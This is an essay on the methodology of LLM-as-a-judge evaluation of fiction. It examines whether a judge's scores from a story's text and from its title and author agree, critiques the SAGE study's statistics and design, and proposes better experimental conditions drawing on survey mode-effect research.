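# Mode invariance in LLM text evaluation: do judgements from the text and judgements from its metadata agree?

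## What it means for a judgement not to depend on the input mode

Large language models now grade student essays, translations, the answers of other models and, more recently, short stories and scientific papers. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. A judge that receives a story can assess the text itself, but it can also produce a score from only the title and the author's name, because its training data included reviews, textbooks and encyclopaedia articles about well-known works. The input mode is the kind of information that the judge receives about a text. An evaluation is mode invariant if the judge's scores stay the same, within a stated margin, when the input mode changes.

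Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, reported near-perfect mode invariance for a judge that scored 100 short stories from their text and from their metadata. But two sets of scores can be "the same" in several senses, and a judge could meet some of them without ever assessing the stories.

### How a language model scores a text

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of published studies, says that a judge may receive an instruction, the text to assess, a rubric describing the qualities that count, and sometimes a reference answer. The model receives all of this as a single prompt and continues it with a score, a label, a ranking or a written assessment. The review also sorts the ways researchers check their judges. Some researchers compare the output with human ratings, some test only whether the judge is consistent with itself, and some do neither.

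Wang and Zhou's rubric has twelve dimensions, each scored from 1.0 to 5.0. One of them is psychological interiority, the depth of access a story gives to its characters' inner lives. Wang and Zhou place Franz Kafka's *The Metamorphosis* low on this dimension because it presents the feelings of its hero, Gregor Samsa, as bare states (guilty, troubled) with little psychological depth. The prompt defines the dimension and asks for a score with evidence, and the judge then revises its answer over four further rounds.

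Scores vary even when the prompt stays the same. A language model usually picks each word, or piece of a word, at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same story might get 3.8 on one run and 4.1 on the next. The usual remedy is to repeat the test. *What is Good?* (2026), a study of how a model judges literary quality, used five independent runs. Rounds of self-revision within one run can't replace independent runs, because each round starts from the previous round's scores.

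Repeating a judgement also doesn't remove an error that recurs on every run, such as a preference for longer answers. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the term "LLM-as-a-judge" in 2023, found that strong models agreed with human judgements more than 80% of the time but favoured longer answers regardless of quality.

### One story, two inputs

In content-only mode, the judge receives the text of *The Metamorphosis* without the title, author or other identifying information. Wang and Zhou call this "content-limit" mode and also instruct the judge to use no prior knowledge and to cite passages for every claim. In metadata-only mode, which they call "title-limit", the judge receives the title and author's name but no text. It is told to report what critics and scholars have concluded, and to leave out its own opinion where they agree. In partial-text mode, the judge sees only part of the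 work, such as the title and abstract of a scientific paper.

Suppose the judge gives Kafka's *The Metamorphosis* 4.2 from the text and 4.1 from the title and author. The judge may have found the same merits in the text that critics have found, in which case two separate sources of evidence agree. But it may instead have identified the story from details such as Gregor Samsa waking up as an insect, which is known as recognition. Both scores would then come from Kafka's reputation, and their agreement would not be independent evidence of the story's quality. Instructing the model to ignore its prior knowledge does not rule this out, because the knowledge is still in the model.

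Relying on reputation may do little harm when a judge rates Kafka, whose reputation is well earned, but it matters when the judge rates an unpublished story by a first-time author. The model has nothing to recall about the title or the name, so in metadata-only mode it can at best fall back on a category prior, the score it would give to a typical text of that kind. In content-only mode, a judge that relied on reputation can no longer do so, and its results on famous stories don't predict how it will perform. Much of the text that people want a machine to grade is similarly unfamiliar to the model, including new manuscripts, coursework and the output of other models. If the judge does assess what it reads, and its recall of the critics leads to the same scores, then someone who wants to rate a large library of well-known books can supply only the metadata instead of the full texts, which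 are long and often in copyright.

### Quality, mode effect and noise

Survey researchers met a version of this problem when they moved from telephone interviews to web questionnaires. They call a difference in answers a "mode effect" when it is caused by how the questions are asked. Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web* (2015) measured such effects by randomly assigning 3,003 people to phone or web and asking them the same 60 questions. The results differed by an average of 5.5 percentage points, ranging from 0 to 18 points on individual questions. On the phone, 62% of respondents said they were very satisfied with their family life, compared with 44% on the web. People seem to describe themselves more positively to an interviewer than in a web questionnaire.

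The difference alone is not enough to conclude that the web answers are the honest ones. Lück, Schumann and colleagues (2026), in *How do Modes of Data Collection Affect the Measurement of Demographic Key Indicators?*, distinguish the bias of a mode from the mode effect. The bias is the distance between a mode's result and the true value, which is usually unknown. The mode effect is the difference between the biases of two modes, and we cannot tell from it which bias is larger.

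The same distinction carries over to texts. Let C_i be the score of text i in content-only mode and M_i its score in metadata-only mode. Each has three parts:

C_i = q_i + c_i + e_i

M_i = q_i + m_i + f_i

Here q_i is the quality of the text, c_i and m_i are the shifts that the two input modes add to it (the biases, in Lück and colleagues' terms), and e_i and f_i are noise, the part that changes from run to run. If fame inflates the score of Kafka's story, m_i is positive. If the judge undervalues flat, reportorial prose, c_i is negative. Subtracting one line from the other gives

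C_i − M_i = (c_i − m_i) + (e_i − f_i)

The mode effect on text i is c_i − m_i, since the quality q_i cancels out. Averaging over k independent runs divides the variance of the noise by k but does not change the mode effect. The difference would be zero if both modes were free of bias, but also if both overrated the text by 0.8 points. Recognition produces the second situation because it pulls c_i towards m_i.

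The notation assumes that a story has one quality on one scale, which many critics would dispute. In practice, the closest substitute for q_i is an outside standard E_i, such as the average rating of a group of experts, who have their own biases.

A model is easier to study than a person in one respect, because a model that starts each run afresh can score the same text in both modes without remembering its first score. C_i − M_i can therefore be computed for each text. A person who has answered a question by phone remembers it when asked again on the web, which is a good reason to compare separate groups, as Pew did.

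### Four claims that "equivalent" can make

Saying that two input modes give equivalent judgements can mean any of four things, ordered roughly from weak to strong. The equivalence margin, δ, is the largest difference that still counts as equivalent. The researcher sets it before the test.

| Claim | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Equal averages | The mean of all C_i and the mean of all M_i differ by at most δ |
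| Same ranking | If text i scores above text j in one mode, it does so in the other |
| Item-level agreement | C_i and M_i differ by at most δ for each text |
| Equal accuracy | C_i and M_i both track the outside standard E_i, and equally well |

Two modes can easily have equal averages by accident, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In Pew's survey, 50% of white respondents said on the phone that black people face a lot of discrimination, compared with 37% on the web. Among black respondents the difference was reversed, with 71% saying so on the phone and 86% on the web. In a sample made up half of each group, the two differences would have almost cancelled, and the mode would have seemed to have no effect on the answers.

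Two input modes can produce the same average score and still rank texts differently. ACT (2020), an American testing organisation, summarises a 1993 meta-analysis by Mead and Drasgow of tests taken on paper and on computer. Across all the studies, average scores differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. The two versions correlated at .97 for timed tests limited mainly by difficulty, but at .72 for tests of speed, which is low enough for many candidates to change places. Rankings can also agree when averages differ. When Wang and Zhou had a second model score 30 of their stories, its scores were about half a point lower but put the stories in a broadly similar order, though this compares two judges rather than two input modes. Guidelines from the 1980s for computerised psychological tests called for agreement in both averages and rankings, but allowed testers to rescale the computer scores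 first.

*Measurement equivalence in mixed mode surveys* describes another example, from a Belgian crime survey. The survey's questions about the police measured the underlying attitude in the same way by telephone as by post or web, but telephone respondents still came out as more favourable to the police.

Item-level agreement is a stricter requirement. If no text's score changes by more than δ between modes, the average scores also differ by at most δ, and any two texts whose scores are more than 2δ apart in one mode keep their order in the other. Examination researchers similarly compare parts as well as totals. Kim and Huynh, in *Comparability of Computer and Paper-and-Pencil Versions of Algebra and Biology Assessments*, compared whole tests, subtests and single questions, and also looked for signs that the computer version measured a different ability. The value of item-level agreement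 depends on the margin, because a margin of half a point is very easy to meet when most scores are close to 4.

The other three claims do not imply equal accuracy, because they compare the modes with each other and not with the experts' rating, E_i. A judge could give the same averages and the same ranking in both modes even if that ranking reversed the experts' ranking. Item-level agreement comes closest to implying equal accuracy, because if two scores are within δ of each other, their distances from the experts' rating differ by at most δ. Both distances can still be large. If a judge gives a famous story 4.5 in both modes and experts rate it 3.5, the modes agree perfectly but both scores are off by a point.

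Scores from two modes can agree within a small margin on every text even when one mode can't distinguish between the texts. Suppose experts rate four stories by established authors at 3.8, 3.9, 4.1 and 4.2. In content-only mode, the judge reproduces these ratings exactly. In metadata-only mode, it has no information about the individual stories, so it gives each one its prior for the category, 4.0. The averages are identical and no score differs by more than 0.2, so with a margin of 0.3 the modes agree on every text. But an editor couldn't use the metadata-only scores to pick the best story, because all four are tied.

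Neither mode can serve as the missing standard, either. In an experiment in Germany, Croatia and Portugal, Lück and colleagues found that web respondents named fewer people in their social networks than face-to-face respondents did, probably because typing in names is a chore. Face-to-face respondents reported more happiness and life satisfaction, probably because an interviewer was present. If these explanations are right, the web answers were worse for social networks, and the interview answers were worse for happiness and life satisfaction.

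### Richards's unsigned poems

Literary studies have a precedent for content-only mode. In the 1920s the Cambridge critic I. A. Richards handed out printed sheets of poems, four at a time, without titles or authors, and asked his audiences, mostly undergraduates studying English, to comment on them in writing. They had a week, and most read every poem at least four times. Richards also removed other clues by modernising John Donne's spelling and disguising a reference to the war in a poem by an army chaplain. In *Practical Criticism*, Richards (1929) reports that his readers rarely recognised the authors. A language model trained on much of the published canon is more likely to recognise them.

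The verdicts had little to do with the poets' fame. By Richards's rough count, 30% of readers favoured Donne's sonnet and 42% were against it. For Gerard Manley Hopkins's poem the figures were 31% and 59%, and for one by the little-known J. D. C. Pellew they were 54% and 31%. Only 5% liked a poem by Longfellow. Richards warned against relying on these figures, since people liked and disliked the poems for such different reasons, but he firmly concluded that in ordinary reading "we take a hint for our response from the poet's reputation." He thought much of the admiration for Milton or Shelley went to an idol and not to the poetry.

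He found that many readers could not work out what the poems meant even with the name removed. Others felt unable to form an opinion without an author, a period or a place in an anthology to go by. In the notation above, c_i was large for these readers, and a name might have helped some of them as much as it misled others. The experiment nevertheless had a lasting influence on teaching. According to the University of Cambridge's *Introduction to Practical Criticism*, exercises of this kind are still part of literature examinations at almost all levels.

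Richards collected no verdicts in metadata-only mode, so he could compare his readers' opinions only with the poets' general standing, a loose substitute for M_i. His claim about reputation rests on that comparison and on his experience as a teacher. To test it properly, he would have needed the same readers to rate the same poems from the poets' names alone, with no memory of having read them.

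## The study that scored stories from their texts and from their titles

Wang and Zhou had a language model rate 100 short stories from their titles and, separately, from their text. Richards's readers, by contrast, never rated a poem from the poet's name alone. Wang and Zhou described the experiment in two papers, in May and September 2026. Both papers use the same stories and report the same average scores, but they differ on some of the statistics and on what the agreement between the title and text ratings proves.

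SAGE, the framework Wang and Zhou were testing, grades fiction in six layers. The lower three measure observable features of a text by fixed rules, and Wang and Zhou left them for later work. In the upper three, a judge assesses how a story treats culture, emotion and existential questions. They mainly wanted to find where machine-written stories fall short of human ones. They compared the input modes to check that the scores did not depend on where the judge got its information.

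### The stories

Half of the corpus consists of 50 canonical stories from 1835 to 1990, by writers such as Chekhov, Joyce, Borges, Lu Xun and Woolf, whose work appears regularly on university syllabuses. Another 30 stories are pulp fiction from 1880 to 1950, covering the adventure, horror, western, detective and early science fiction of commercial magazines like *Weird Tales* and *Black Mask*. Some of the pulp authors are well known, including H. P. Lovecraft and Edgar Rice Burroughs, who both appear many times in the training data of a model trained on the internet.

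Language models wrote the last 20 stories. Wang and Zhou took them from a public collection for which, according to lars76's *Story Evaluation Dataset*, 15 models each wrote 568 stories from simple prompts that set a topic and a length. They chose ten stories with high quality scores, five with average scores and five with low ones. In the May paper they call these scores human ratings, but lars76 names four evaluators, all of them language models. If SAGE reproduced the three quality levels, that would show only that one model agrees with others.

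Wang and Zhou also say they controlled for length by using only stories of 2,000 to 8,000 words, but the complete stories in the collection have about 1,000 to 2,000 words. If the machine-written stories are much shorter than the rest, some of their low scores may come from the preference for longer texts that Zheng and colleagues found in model judges.

A third discrepancy bears directly on the mode comparison. In metadata-only mode, the judge was supposed to receive each story's title and author, but lars76 records neither. It records the prompt, theme, period and name of the model that wrote the story. It is unclear what the judge received for these 20 stories. It would learn almost nothing from an invented title, but it would learn that a machine wrote the story if the author field held a model's name.

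### Twelve dimensions and one judge

The twelve dimensions of the rubric fall into three layers of four.

| Layer | Dimension | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural | Intersectional power dynamics | How class, gender, race and institutions distribute power |
| | Cultural voice and perspective | Whether the story presents a culture from inside or outside |
| | Cultural specificity | Precise detail of time, place and custom |
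| | Cultural pattern complexity | Whether more than one cultural logic is at work |
| Emotional | Affective complexity | Mixed, contradictory and changing feelings |
| | Psychological interiority | Access to the characters' inner lives |
| | Emotional granularity | Fine distinctions between feelings |
| | Emotional-narrative coherence | Feelings that follow from the events |
| Existential | Life philosophy | A coherent position on how to live |
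| | Moral reflection | Moral conflicts without an easy answer |
| | Human condition | Mortality, suffering and other limits of life |
| | Meaning exploration | How people make meaning, or lose it |

Wang and Zhou use well-known works to argue that a story can rate high on one dimension and low on another. In Hemingway's "Hills Like White Elephants", a couple discuss a subject that neither will name. Drawing on literary criticism, Wang and Zhou rate the story as having great affective complexity but almost no psychological interiority, because Hemingway never enters either character's mind. Such differences matter for the mode comparison because Wang and Zhou report it only by layer. Two modes could produce different scores for both a story's complexity and its interiority but the same emotional score.

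The study used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge, with reasoning set to medium. The rubric describes scores of 3.0 to 3.5 as moderate and 4.0 to 4.5 as strong, but it doesn't describe scores between 3.5 and 4.0, where the average for every layer falls in both modes. The rubric also defines the highest band by "extensive textual evidence", which the judge doesn't have when it scores from the title alone.

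### Five rounds and a validator

The judge scores one layer of one story at a time, in five rounds. In the first round it extracts the relevant material, scores the four dimensions and rates its confidence in each score. In the second it checks its answer for bias. For the cultural layer it checks whether it has invented historical details, for the emotional layer whether it has mistaken restraint for shallowness, and for the existential layer whether it has imposed the ideas of Sartre or Camus on a story from a Buddhist or Confucian tradition. In the third round it checks that it has kept to its layer. In the fourth it reviews the evidence and may lower its confidence but not change the scores. In the fifth it produces the final scores.

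Between the fourth and fifth rounds, 98.8% of the scores changed by less than 0.3. Wang and Zhou call this convergence and count it as evidence of reliability, but it is weak evidence because the rounds are not independent runs and the fourth does not change the scores. The study ran each combination of story, layer and mode only once (100 stories × 3 layers × 2 modes = 600 evaluations), so it cannot estimate the noise between runs.

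A validator, also GPT-5-mini, then gives its own scores in a single pass. More than 94% of them came within half a point of the judge's, and the average difference was below 0.3. How much this agreement means depends on whether the validator had seen the judge's answer. According to the main text of the May paper, it had not, but according to the appendix, it received the complete five-round conversation, and its instructions include the warning "Do not automatically agree." In September, Wang and Zhou again write that the validator had no access to the judge's output, but they also ask it to find bias and invented claims in the judge's reasoning, which it could hardly do without reading it. If the appendix is right, the 94% agreement measures how often a model endorses scores it has just read.

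### Two prompts that ask different questions

The May paper includes the opening prompts for the cultural layer in both modes. The prompts differ in more than the information the judge receives.

| | Content-only mode | Metadata-only mode |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The story, without title, author or publication details | The title and author, without the story |
| Task | Assess the story's cultural representation | Summarise how critics and scholars have assessed it |
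| Prior knowledge | Forbidden, beyond what the text itself provides | Required, including how critical opinion has changed over time |
| Evidence | Specific passages for every claim | Specific critics or schools of criticism |
| The judge's own opinion | The basis of the score | Excluded where scholarly opinion gives clear guidance |
| Output | Four scores from 1.0 to 5.0, with reasons | Four scores from 1.0 to 5.0, with reasons |

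The first prompt calls for criticism and the second for a report on other people's criticism. Even a perfect judge would sometimes answer them differently, because critics overrate some stories and neglect others. A difference between the modes could therefore come from the information provided or from the question, and this design cannot separate them.

The second prompt is also worded as if critics have written about the story. That assumption is safe for Joyce's "The Dead", less safe for a minor western from a 1920s magazine, and false for a story that Llama wrote for a dataset. The judge must separate well-supported consensus from speculation and note where critics disagree. The prompt has no instructions for a story that no critic has written about, but the judge must still give it four scores.

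### What the two modes gave

The averages over all 100 stories were almost the same.

| Layer | Content-only | Metadata-only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural | 3.63 | 3.65 | +0.02 |
| Emotional | 3.98 | 3.93 | −0.05 |
| Existential | 3.60 | 3.59 | −0.01 |
| Overall | 3.74 | 3.72 | −0.01 |

(The overall difference is −0.01 and not −0.02 because of rounding.)

Wang and Zhou ran a paired t-test on each layer to check whether the average difference between a story's two scores was further from zero than chance would explain. They found no significant difference on any layer (all p > 0.05). This is weaker evidence of agreement than showing that the difference lies within an equivalence margin, which they did not set.

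An overall average could hide differences that cancel out, as the answers of black and white respondents nearly did in Pew's survey. If fame raised the metadata-only scores of the canonical stories and obscurity lowered those of the machine-written ones, the averages might still match. The September paper checks for this by comparing the modes within each category of story, where the largest difference was 0.09.

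Whether 0.09 is small depends on what one wants to tell apart. These are the averages for the three categories, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Layer | Canonical | Pulp | LLM-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural | 3.96 (0.41) | 3.83 (0.36) | 2.55 (0.62) |
| Emotional | 4.15 (0.31) | 4.04 (0.24) | 3.36 (0.59) |
| Existential | 3.95 (0.57) | 3.68 (0.56) | 2.59 (0.57) |
| Average | 4.02 | 3.85 | 2.83 |

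A mode effect of 0.09 points hardly matters next to the 1.19-point gap between canonical and machine-written stories. But it is about half the average gap between canonical and pulp stories (0.17), and nearly as large as the gap between those two groups on the emotional layer.

The category averages combine both modes, so half of the evaluations behind them came from a judge that had not read the stories. The mean of the three emotional averages, weighted by the number of stories, is 3.96, between 3.98 in content-only mode and 3.93 in metadata-only mode. Combining the modes affects the central finding of Wang and Zhou's September paper, which reports that machine-written stories come fairly close to human ones in emotion but fall much further behind in cultural criticism and philosophical depth. Wang and Zhou suggest that models can learn emotional patterns from their training data but lack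 a standpoint of their own.

### Where the two papers disagree

In May, Wang and Zhou reported that canonical stories scored significantly higher than pulp stories on all three layers (p < 0.001). In September, they reported the same averages but no significant difference on any layer.

The published figures support the September version. For 50 canonical and 30 pulp stories, the averages and standard deviations give t-values (the difference divided by its standard error) of about 1.4 for the cultural layer, 1.7 for the emotional and 2.1 for the existential. A p-value below 0.001 requires a t-value of about 3.4. Counting each story twice, once for each mode, would raise the three values only to about 2.0, 2.4 and 2.9. The existential difference is borderline on its own and is not significant after the correction for multiple comparisons that Wang and Zhou say they applied in May.

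So the study provides good evidence that this judge separates human stories from machine-written ones, but little evidence that it separates the canon from pulp. This limits what the agreement between the modes can show. If the judge scores the machine-written stories far below the rest in both modes, the scores will agree on the easiest distinction in the corpus, which the judge could draw without knowing anything about the individual story.

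Neither paper reports whether the modes agree story by story. Wang and Zhou report correlations between the layers (0.65 to 0.68, over all stories in both modes) and, in the September paper, between two models, but not between the modes. They also don't report the typical distance between a story's two scores, although they needed each story's difference to run the t-tests. "Equivalent" can mean four things, and their published results address only the weakest, equal averages. In the September paper, they list the scores from all 600 evaluations and a catalogue of the stories among their public files. Those files should be enough to calculate C_i − M_i for every story, and the catalogue might show what they used as title and author for the machine-written ones.

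### A second model as judge

The May experiment used a single model, which Wang and Zhou acknowledged as a limitation. For the September paper, a second model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, scored 30 of the stories.

| Layer | Correlation (r) | Average distance between scores | GPT-5-mini average | Claude Sonnet average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural | 0.812 | 0.705 | 3.46 | 2.87 |
| Emotional | 0.636 | 0.622 | 3.83 | 3.39 |
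| Existential | 0.797 | 0.614 | 3.44 | 2.97 |
| Overall | 0.775 | 0.647 | | |

The two models rank the stories similarly, but their scores differ widely. Wang and Zhou had defined acceptable agreement between the judge and the validator as an average distance below 0.5, and the two models miss that threshold on every layer. Changing the judge shifted the averages by about ten times the largest difference between input modes in the main experiment.

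Wang and Zhou take the correlation as confirmation that the reliability comes from the five-round procedure and not from one model. But the models could also agree because both were trained on much of the same fiction and criticism. The comparison is between models and not modes, but the data may have allowed a test of both. Each layer has 59 pairs of scores, one fewer than 30 stories in two modes would give, which suggests that Claude scored the stories in both modes. Reporting Claude's averages by mode would have tested the study's claim a second time, but the published comparison pools the scores.

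### From two readings to one

Before giving their results, Wang and Zhou say that a systematic difference between the modes would indicate that the judge relies on prior knowledge. Agreement, they say, would suggest that it can both analyse a text and summarise the critics, with consistent results. This reading leaves out the possibility that the judge recognises a story from its text, which can make the modes agree because the judge relies on prior knowledge in both.

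Wang and Zhou discuss the result more carefully in the May paper, where they offer two readings. In the optimistic reading, the judge detects real literary properties, which it can do from the text or from what critics have written about it. In the cautious reading, the style of a famous story may lead the model to use what it learned about the story in training, even if it never identifies the author. Wang and Zhou think both explanations are probably partly right.

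They then conclude that, because the modes agree, one can apply the framework "with equal confidence" to texts with and without an established critical reception, including contemporary work on which scholars have not yet formed a view. Only the optimistic reading supports this conclusion. If the cautious reading is even partly right, the judge's performance on Chekhov is a poor guide to its performance on a new writer. The corpus could not have tested the conclusion for human writers, since it has no recent stories by people. The newest canonical story dates from 1990 and the newest pulp story from 1950. The only texts that clearly lack a critical reception are the 20 by language models.

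Since September, Wang and Zhou have claimed that the agreement within categories rules out the retrieval of reputations as an explanation. Only the 20 machine-written stories could support this claim, because they have no reputation to retrieve. If the two modes agree on those stories too, something other than reputation must produce the agreement, but it need not be an assessment of the text. A judge can give a low score to anything it takes for machine writing, whether or not it has the text. The argument also doesn't apply to the other 80 stories, which have reputations that the judge may well use.

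In the September paper, Wang and Zhou also compared SAGE's rankings with those of scholars on 15 pairs of stories with well-established critical reputations. The rankings matched for 13 pairs: all five on the emotional layer, all five on the existential layer and three of five on the cultural layer. Guessing would get all five pairs on a layer right 1 time in 32. The test shows that the scores are not arbitrary, but it cannot show where they come from, because a judge that only repeated the critics' opinions would do at least as well.

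In the two failures, SAGE placed Lu Xun, a founder of modern Chinese fiction, below Raymond Carver and Robert W. Chambers, a writer of Gothic tales, on cultural representation. Wang and Zhou defend these rankings by arguing that Carver and Chambers have a cultural density that critics have underemphasised. This defence is hard to reconcile with mode invariance. If the stories contain something that critics have missed, a judge that reads them should score them higher than a judge that sees only the title and reports what critics think, so the two modes should disagree on these two authors.

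## Preparing the input modes and choosing the texts

Wang and Zhou gave their judge either a story or its title, asked a different question in each case, and mostly used stories whose fame and quality are correlated. Each choice allows more than one explanation for the agreement between the modes. A researcher can rule out many of these explanations before collecting any scores by adding conditions, matching the prompts and choosing texts to suit the comparison.

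### Five conditions instead of two

A judge can receive the text, the metadata, both or neither. As before, C is its score from the text alone and M is its score from the metadata alone. B is its score when it receives both, and N is its score when it receives only the rubric and a blank identifier such as "Untitled". N measures the judge's category prior for short stories. In a fifth condition, the judge receives the text with a false title or author, and its score is F.

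| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| C − N | What the text adds to the category prior |
| M − N | What the title and author add to the category prior |
| B − C | What true metadata add when the judge already has the text |
| B − M | What the text adds when the judge already has the metadata |
| F − B | The effect of which name the text carries, since both versions carry one |

A study with two conditions can compute only C − M. In the earlier example, the judge gives *The Metamorphosis* 4.2 from the text and 4.1 from the title and author. If the blank identifier also gets 4.1, the agreement means little, because this judge may give about 4.1 to anything. If the blank identifier gets 3.0, both inputs have raised the score by more than a point, although the judge may still have recognised the story from its text. If the full story gets 4.2 under Kafka's name and 3.6 under an unknown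 one, the name affects the score even when the judge has the whole text. C and M alone could not show this effect.

False author names work best on texts the judge can't recognise. A judge that recognises *The Metamorphosis* may treat a copy signed by someone else as plagiarism and mark it down.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, used the same logic on judges that look for errors in machine-written answers. They kept the model, prompt and scoring fixed and varied only what the judge received. In one case, an assistant replied that its sources did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that received only this reply found no error in three runs. When it also received the sources, it flagged the reply, because one source gave a price per square foot. On one benchmark, where chance is 0.5, the best of three judges scored 0.587 without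 the sources, and the worst scored 0.775 with them. The input mattered more than the choice of judge, the reverse of the pattern in Wang and Zhou's data. Checking facts depends on the source more directly than judging fiction does, but the contrast raises the question of how much the SAGE judge used the stories.

Kumar and colleagues also needed more than two conditions, because comparing a full prompt with a bare one would have merged the effects of the different inputs. Giving the judge a plausible but wrong document of the same length as the source raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, so extra text alone did not help. When they varied four inputs separately, the source accounted for all of the improvement in finding errors, while stating the requirements reduced false alarms the most. Showing the judge the user's question improved neither.

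### Removing the identifying information

The text-only condition requires a text without clues to its origin. The clues differ in how much they cost to remove.

| What to remove | What it can give away | What the removal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The work | Part of the meaning, if the title comments on the story |
| Byline and filename | The author, or the fact that a machine wrote the text | Almost nothing |
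| Page headers and dates | The magazine, publisher or period | Context for old-fashioned language and attitudes |
| References | The author of a paper, through self-citation | Evidence of how well the paper uses earlier research |
| Names of characters and places | The work, as with Gregor Samsa | Cultural detail, and clarity about who is who |

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, found that changing a text's filename was enough to change judges' scores. A neutral name such as "Document" is therefore a sensible default for every text.

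Names inside the story are harder to deal with. If a researcher replaces "Dublin" with "PLACE_1", the story's score for cultural specificity should fall even if the judge is perfect. An invented name from the same country and period preserves more of that specificity, but the plot may still identify the story. According to *RAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for anonymisation tools, anonymising a text takes more than removing the obvious identifiers.

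Finance researchers mask company names in the text they give language models, because a model may have memorized what later happened to a company, and they have measured the information this loses. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a firm that announces 10,000 layoffs. From a struggling retailer this is bad news, but from a profitable technology company it may be a sign of discipline. After masking, both announcements read "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", and the model can't distinguish them.

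Wu and colleagues separated this loss from the removal of memory by using transcripts of company earnings calls from after October 2023, when the models' training data ended. GPT-4o-mini estimated the risk of a credit downgrade from each original transcript and from two masked versions. When the score from the original was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade was 6.1 percentage points higher. For the masked versions, the increases were 4.7 and 4.9 points. Since the model could not have remembered the downgrades, masking must have removed useful information.

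The lighter method replaced names, numbers and dates with placeholders. The heavier one also had a model paraphrase the text and check whether it could still identify the company, which cut identification from 66.9% of firms to 9.0%. The two methods lost about the same amount of information, but the lighter one gave much less protection. However, paraphrasing is a poor option for fiction, because it replaces the prose that the judge is supposed to assess.

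Masking can change how a model reads the passages that are left in place. Wu and colleagues asked the model to support each assessment with a quotation and compared the quotations across versions. They attribute about 40% of the loss to changes in the evidence the model cited and about 60% to different assessments of the same evidence. Telling the judge about the masking is unlikely to fix this. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a warning didn't help, and the more capable models lost the most.

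A researcher can borrow the finance design by masking two groups of texts, one famous and one that the judge can't know. Let R be the average score of the original texts and A the average score after masking. For the unknown texts, R − A estimates the cost of masking alone. For the famous texts, it also includes whatever the names contributed through reputation. The difference between the two,

(R − A) for famous texts − (R − A) for unknown texts,

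estimates the contribution of reputation, provided that masking damages both groups equally. It may not, for instance if the famous stories have more local detail to lose. For the main comparison, it is safer to remove only titles, bylines, filenames and headers, and to mask names in a second version of the texts.

### One prompt for every condition

Because Wang and Zhou's two prompts set different tasks, they could hide a mode effect, as the invented averages below show.

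| | Assess the story | Report the critics' view |
|---|---|---|
| Text supplied | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Title and author supplied | 3.4 | 3.7 |

Replacing the text with the title lowers the score by 0.3 in both columns, and asking for the critics' view raises it by 0.3 in both rows. A researcher who compares only the top left and bottom right cells finds 3.7 in each and reports no mode effect. To separate the effect of information from the effect of the task, the researcher has to fill all four cells or keep the task the same.

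The simpler solution is a single prompt with two fields, one for the title and author and one for the text. The researcher fills in each field or marks it "not provided", so the instruction can always be to score the work from whatever information appears below. The instruction can't forbid the judge from using prior knowledge, because the judge needs that knowledge when it has only the title. Researchers can test separately whether such a ban works by comparing prompts with and without it, including the text in both.

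The rubric also has to make sense in every condition. A judge without the text can follow Wang and Zhou's rule that "all scores cite textual evidence" only by quoting from memory or inventing evidence. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, includes an example of invented evidence. A model was asked what had created a muddy channel in a picture it had not received. It answered that a flash flood had, and cited torn-away banks and uprooted trees. The question had mentioned the channel and some rescue workers, and the invented evidence happened to match the picture. A rubric that describes the story ("gives sustained access to a character's thoughts") doesn't require evidence that the judge lacks.

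The numbers on the scale also affect scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini, which Wang and Zhou also used, score the same answers on thirteen numerical scales. After conversion to a range of 0 to 100, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those on a scale of 0 to 5. The share was 20.7% on a benchmark of writing tasks. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, but 10 points in 100 corresponds to 0.4 on SAGE's scale, eight times the largest difference that Wang and Zhou found between modes on any layer. How the judge receives the text can also affect scores. In a small check with one model and one document, Popov got an average of 5.57 out of 10 for text in the prompt and 4.77 for the same text as an uploaded file.

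Finally, the judge needs to be able to abstain when it has no basis for a score. Otherwise it must give a number even to a title it doesn't recognise, and the researcher can't tell a guess from a judgement. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lets judges answer "NA" or "cannot assess" and counts these answers for each judge. Most of the language models' abstentions came from one set of dialogues, and nearly all of those concerned one criterion, recovery from errors. Counting abstentions by dimension could similarly show that a judge will rate an unknown story's coherence from its title but not its moral depth.

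Models don't always choose "no basis" when they should. *AbstentionBench* (2025) measures how often models correctly decline to answer unanswerable questions. Invented titles allow the same measurement here, since "no basis" is always the right answer for them. Abstentions also change which texts enter the comparison. If the judge declines to score obscure works from their titles, the remaining pairs of scores will come mostly from famous works, and the agreement between modes will look more general than it is. The abstention rate for each group of texts should therefore be reported with the scores.

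### Texts that separate fame from quality

If every famous story in a corpus is good and every obscure one is weak, a judge that rates fame will get the same results as one that rates quality. The corpus needs exceptions, such as well-known stories that critics dislike and little-known ones that experts admire. To find them, the researcher needs quality ratings that don't depend on fame, ideally from readers who, like Richards's students, don't know who wrote the texts.

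| Group of texts | What the judge can recall from the metadata | What the group tests |
|---|---|---|
| Famous and admired | A good reputation | Whether the modes agree in the easiest case |
| Famous but poorly regarded | A bad reputation | Whether fame alone raises the score |
| Published but obscure | Little or nothing | Whether agreement survives without much criticism to recall |
| Unpublished, or newer than the training data | Nothing about the work | Whether C can distinguish texts the judge has never met |
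| Invented titles with no text | Nothing | What M measures when there is no work to judge |

A new story by a famous author belongs in the fourth group only if the researcher also hides the author's name, because the author's reputation is older than the story. Unpublished work is easier to control. Popov used four of his own texts, including an exam answer and an overview of junior chess in Wales, none of which had been online. He chose them partly because they were not very good, which left the judges room to raise or lower their scores.

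With invented titles, the researcher can vary one clue at a time. A title with no author shows what the wording contributes. Adding Kafka's name tests whether the judge rates the author, and replacing it with a language model's name tests how the judge treats machine writing. The researcher should first check that no real work has the same title.

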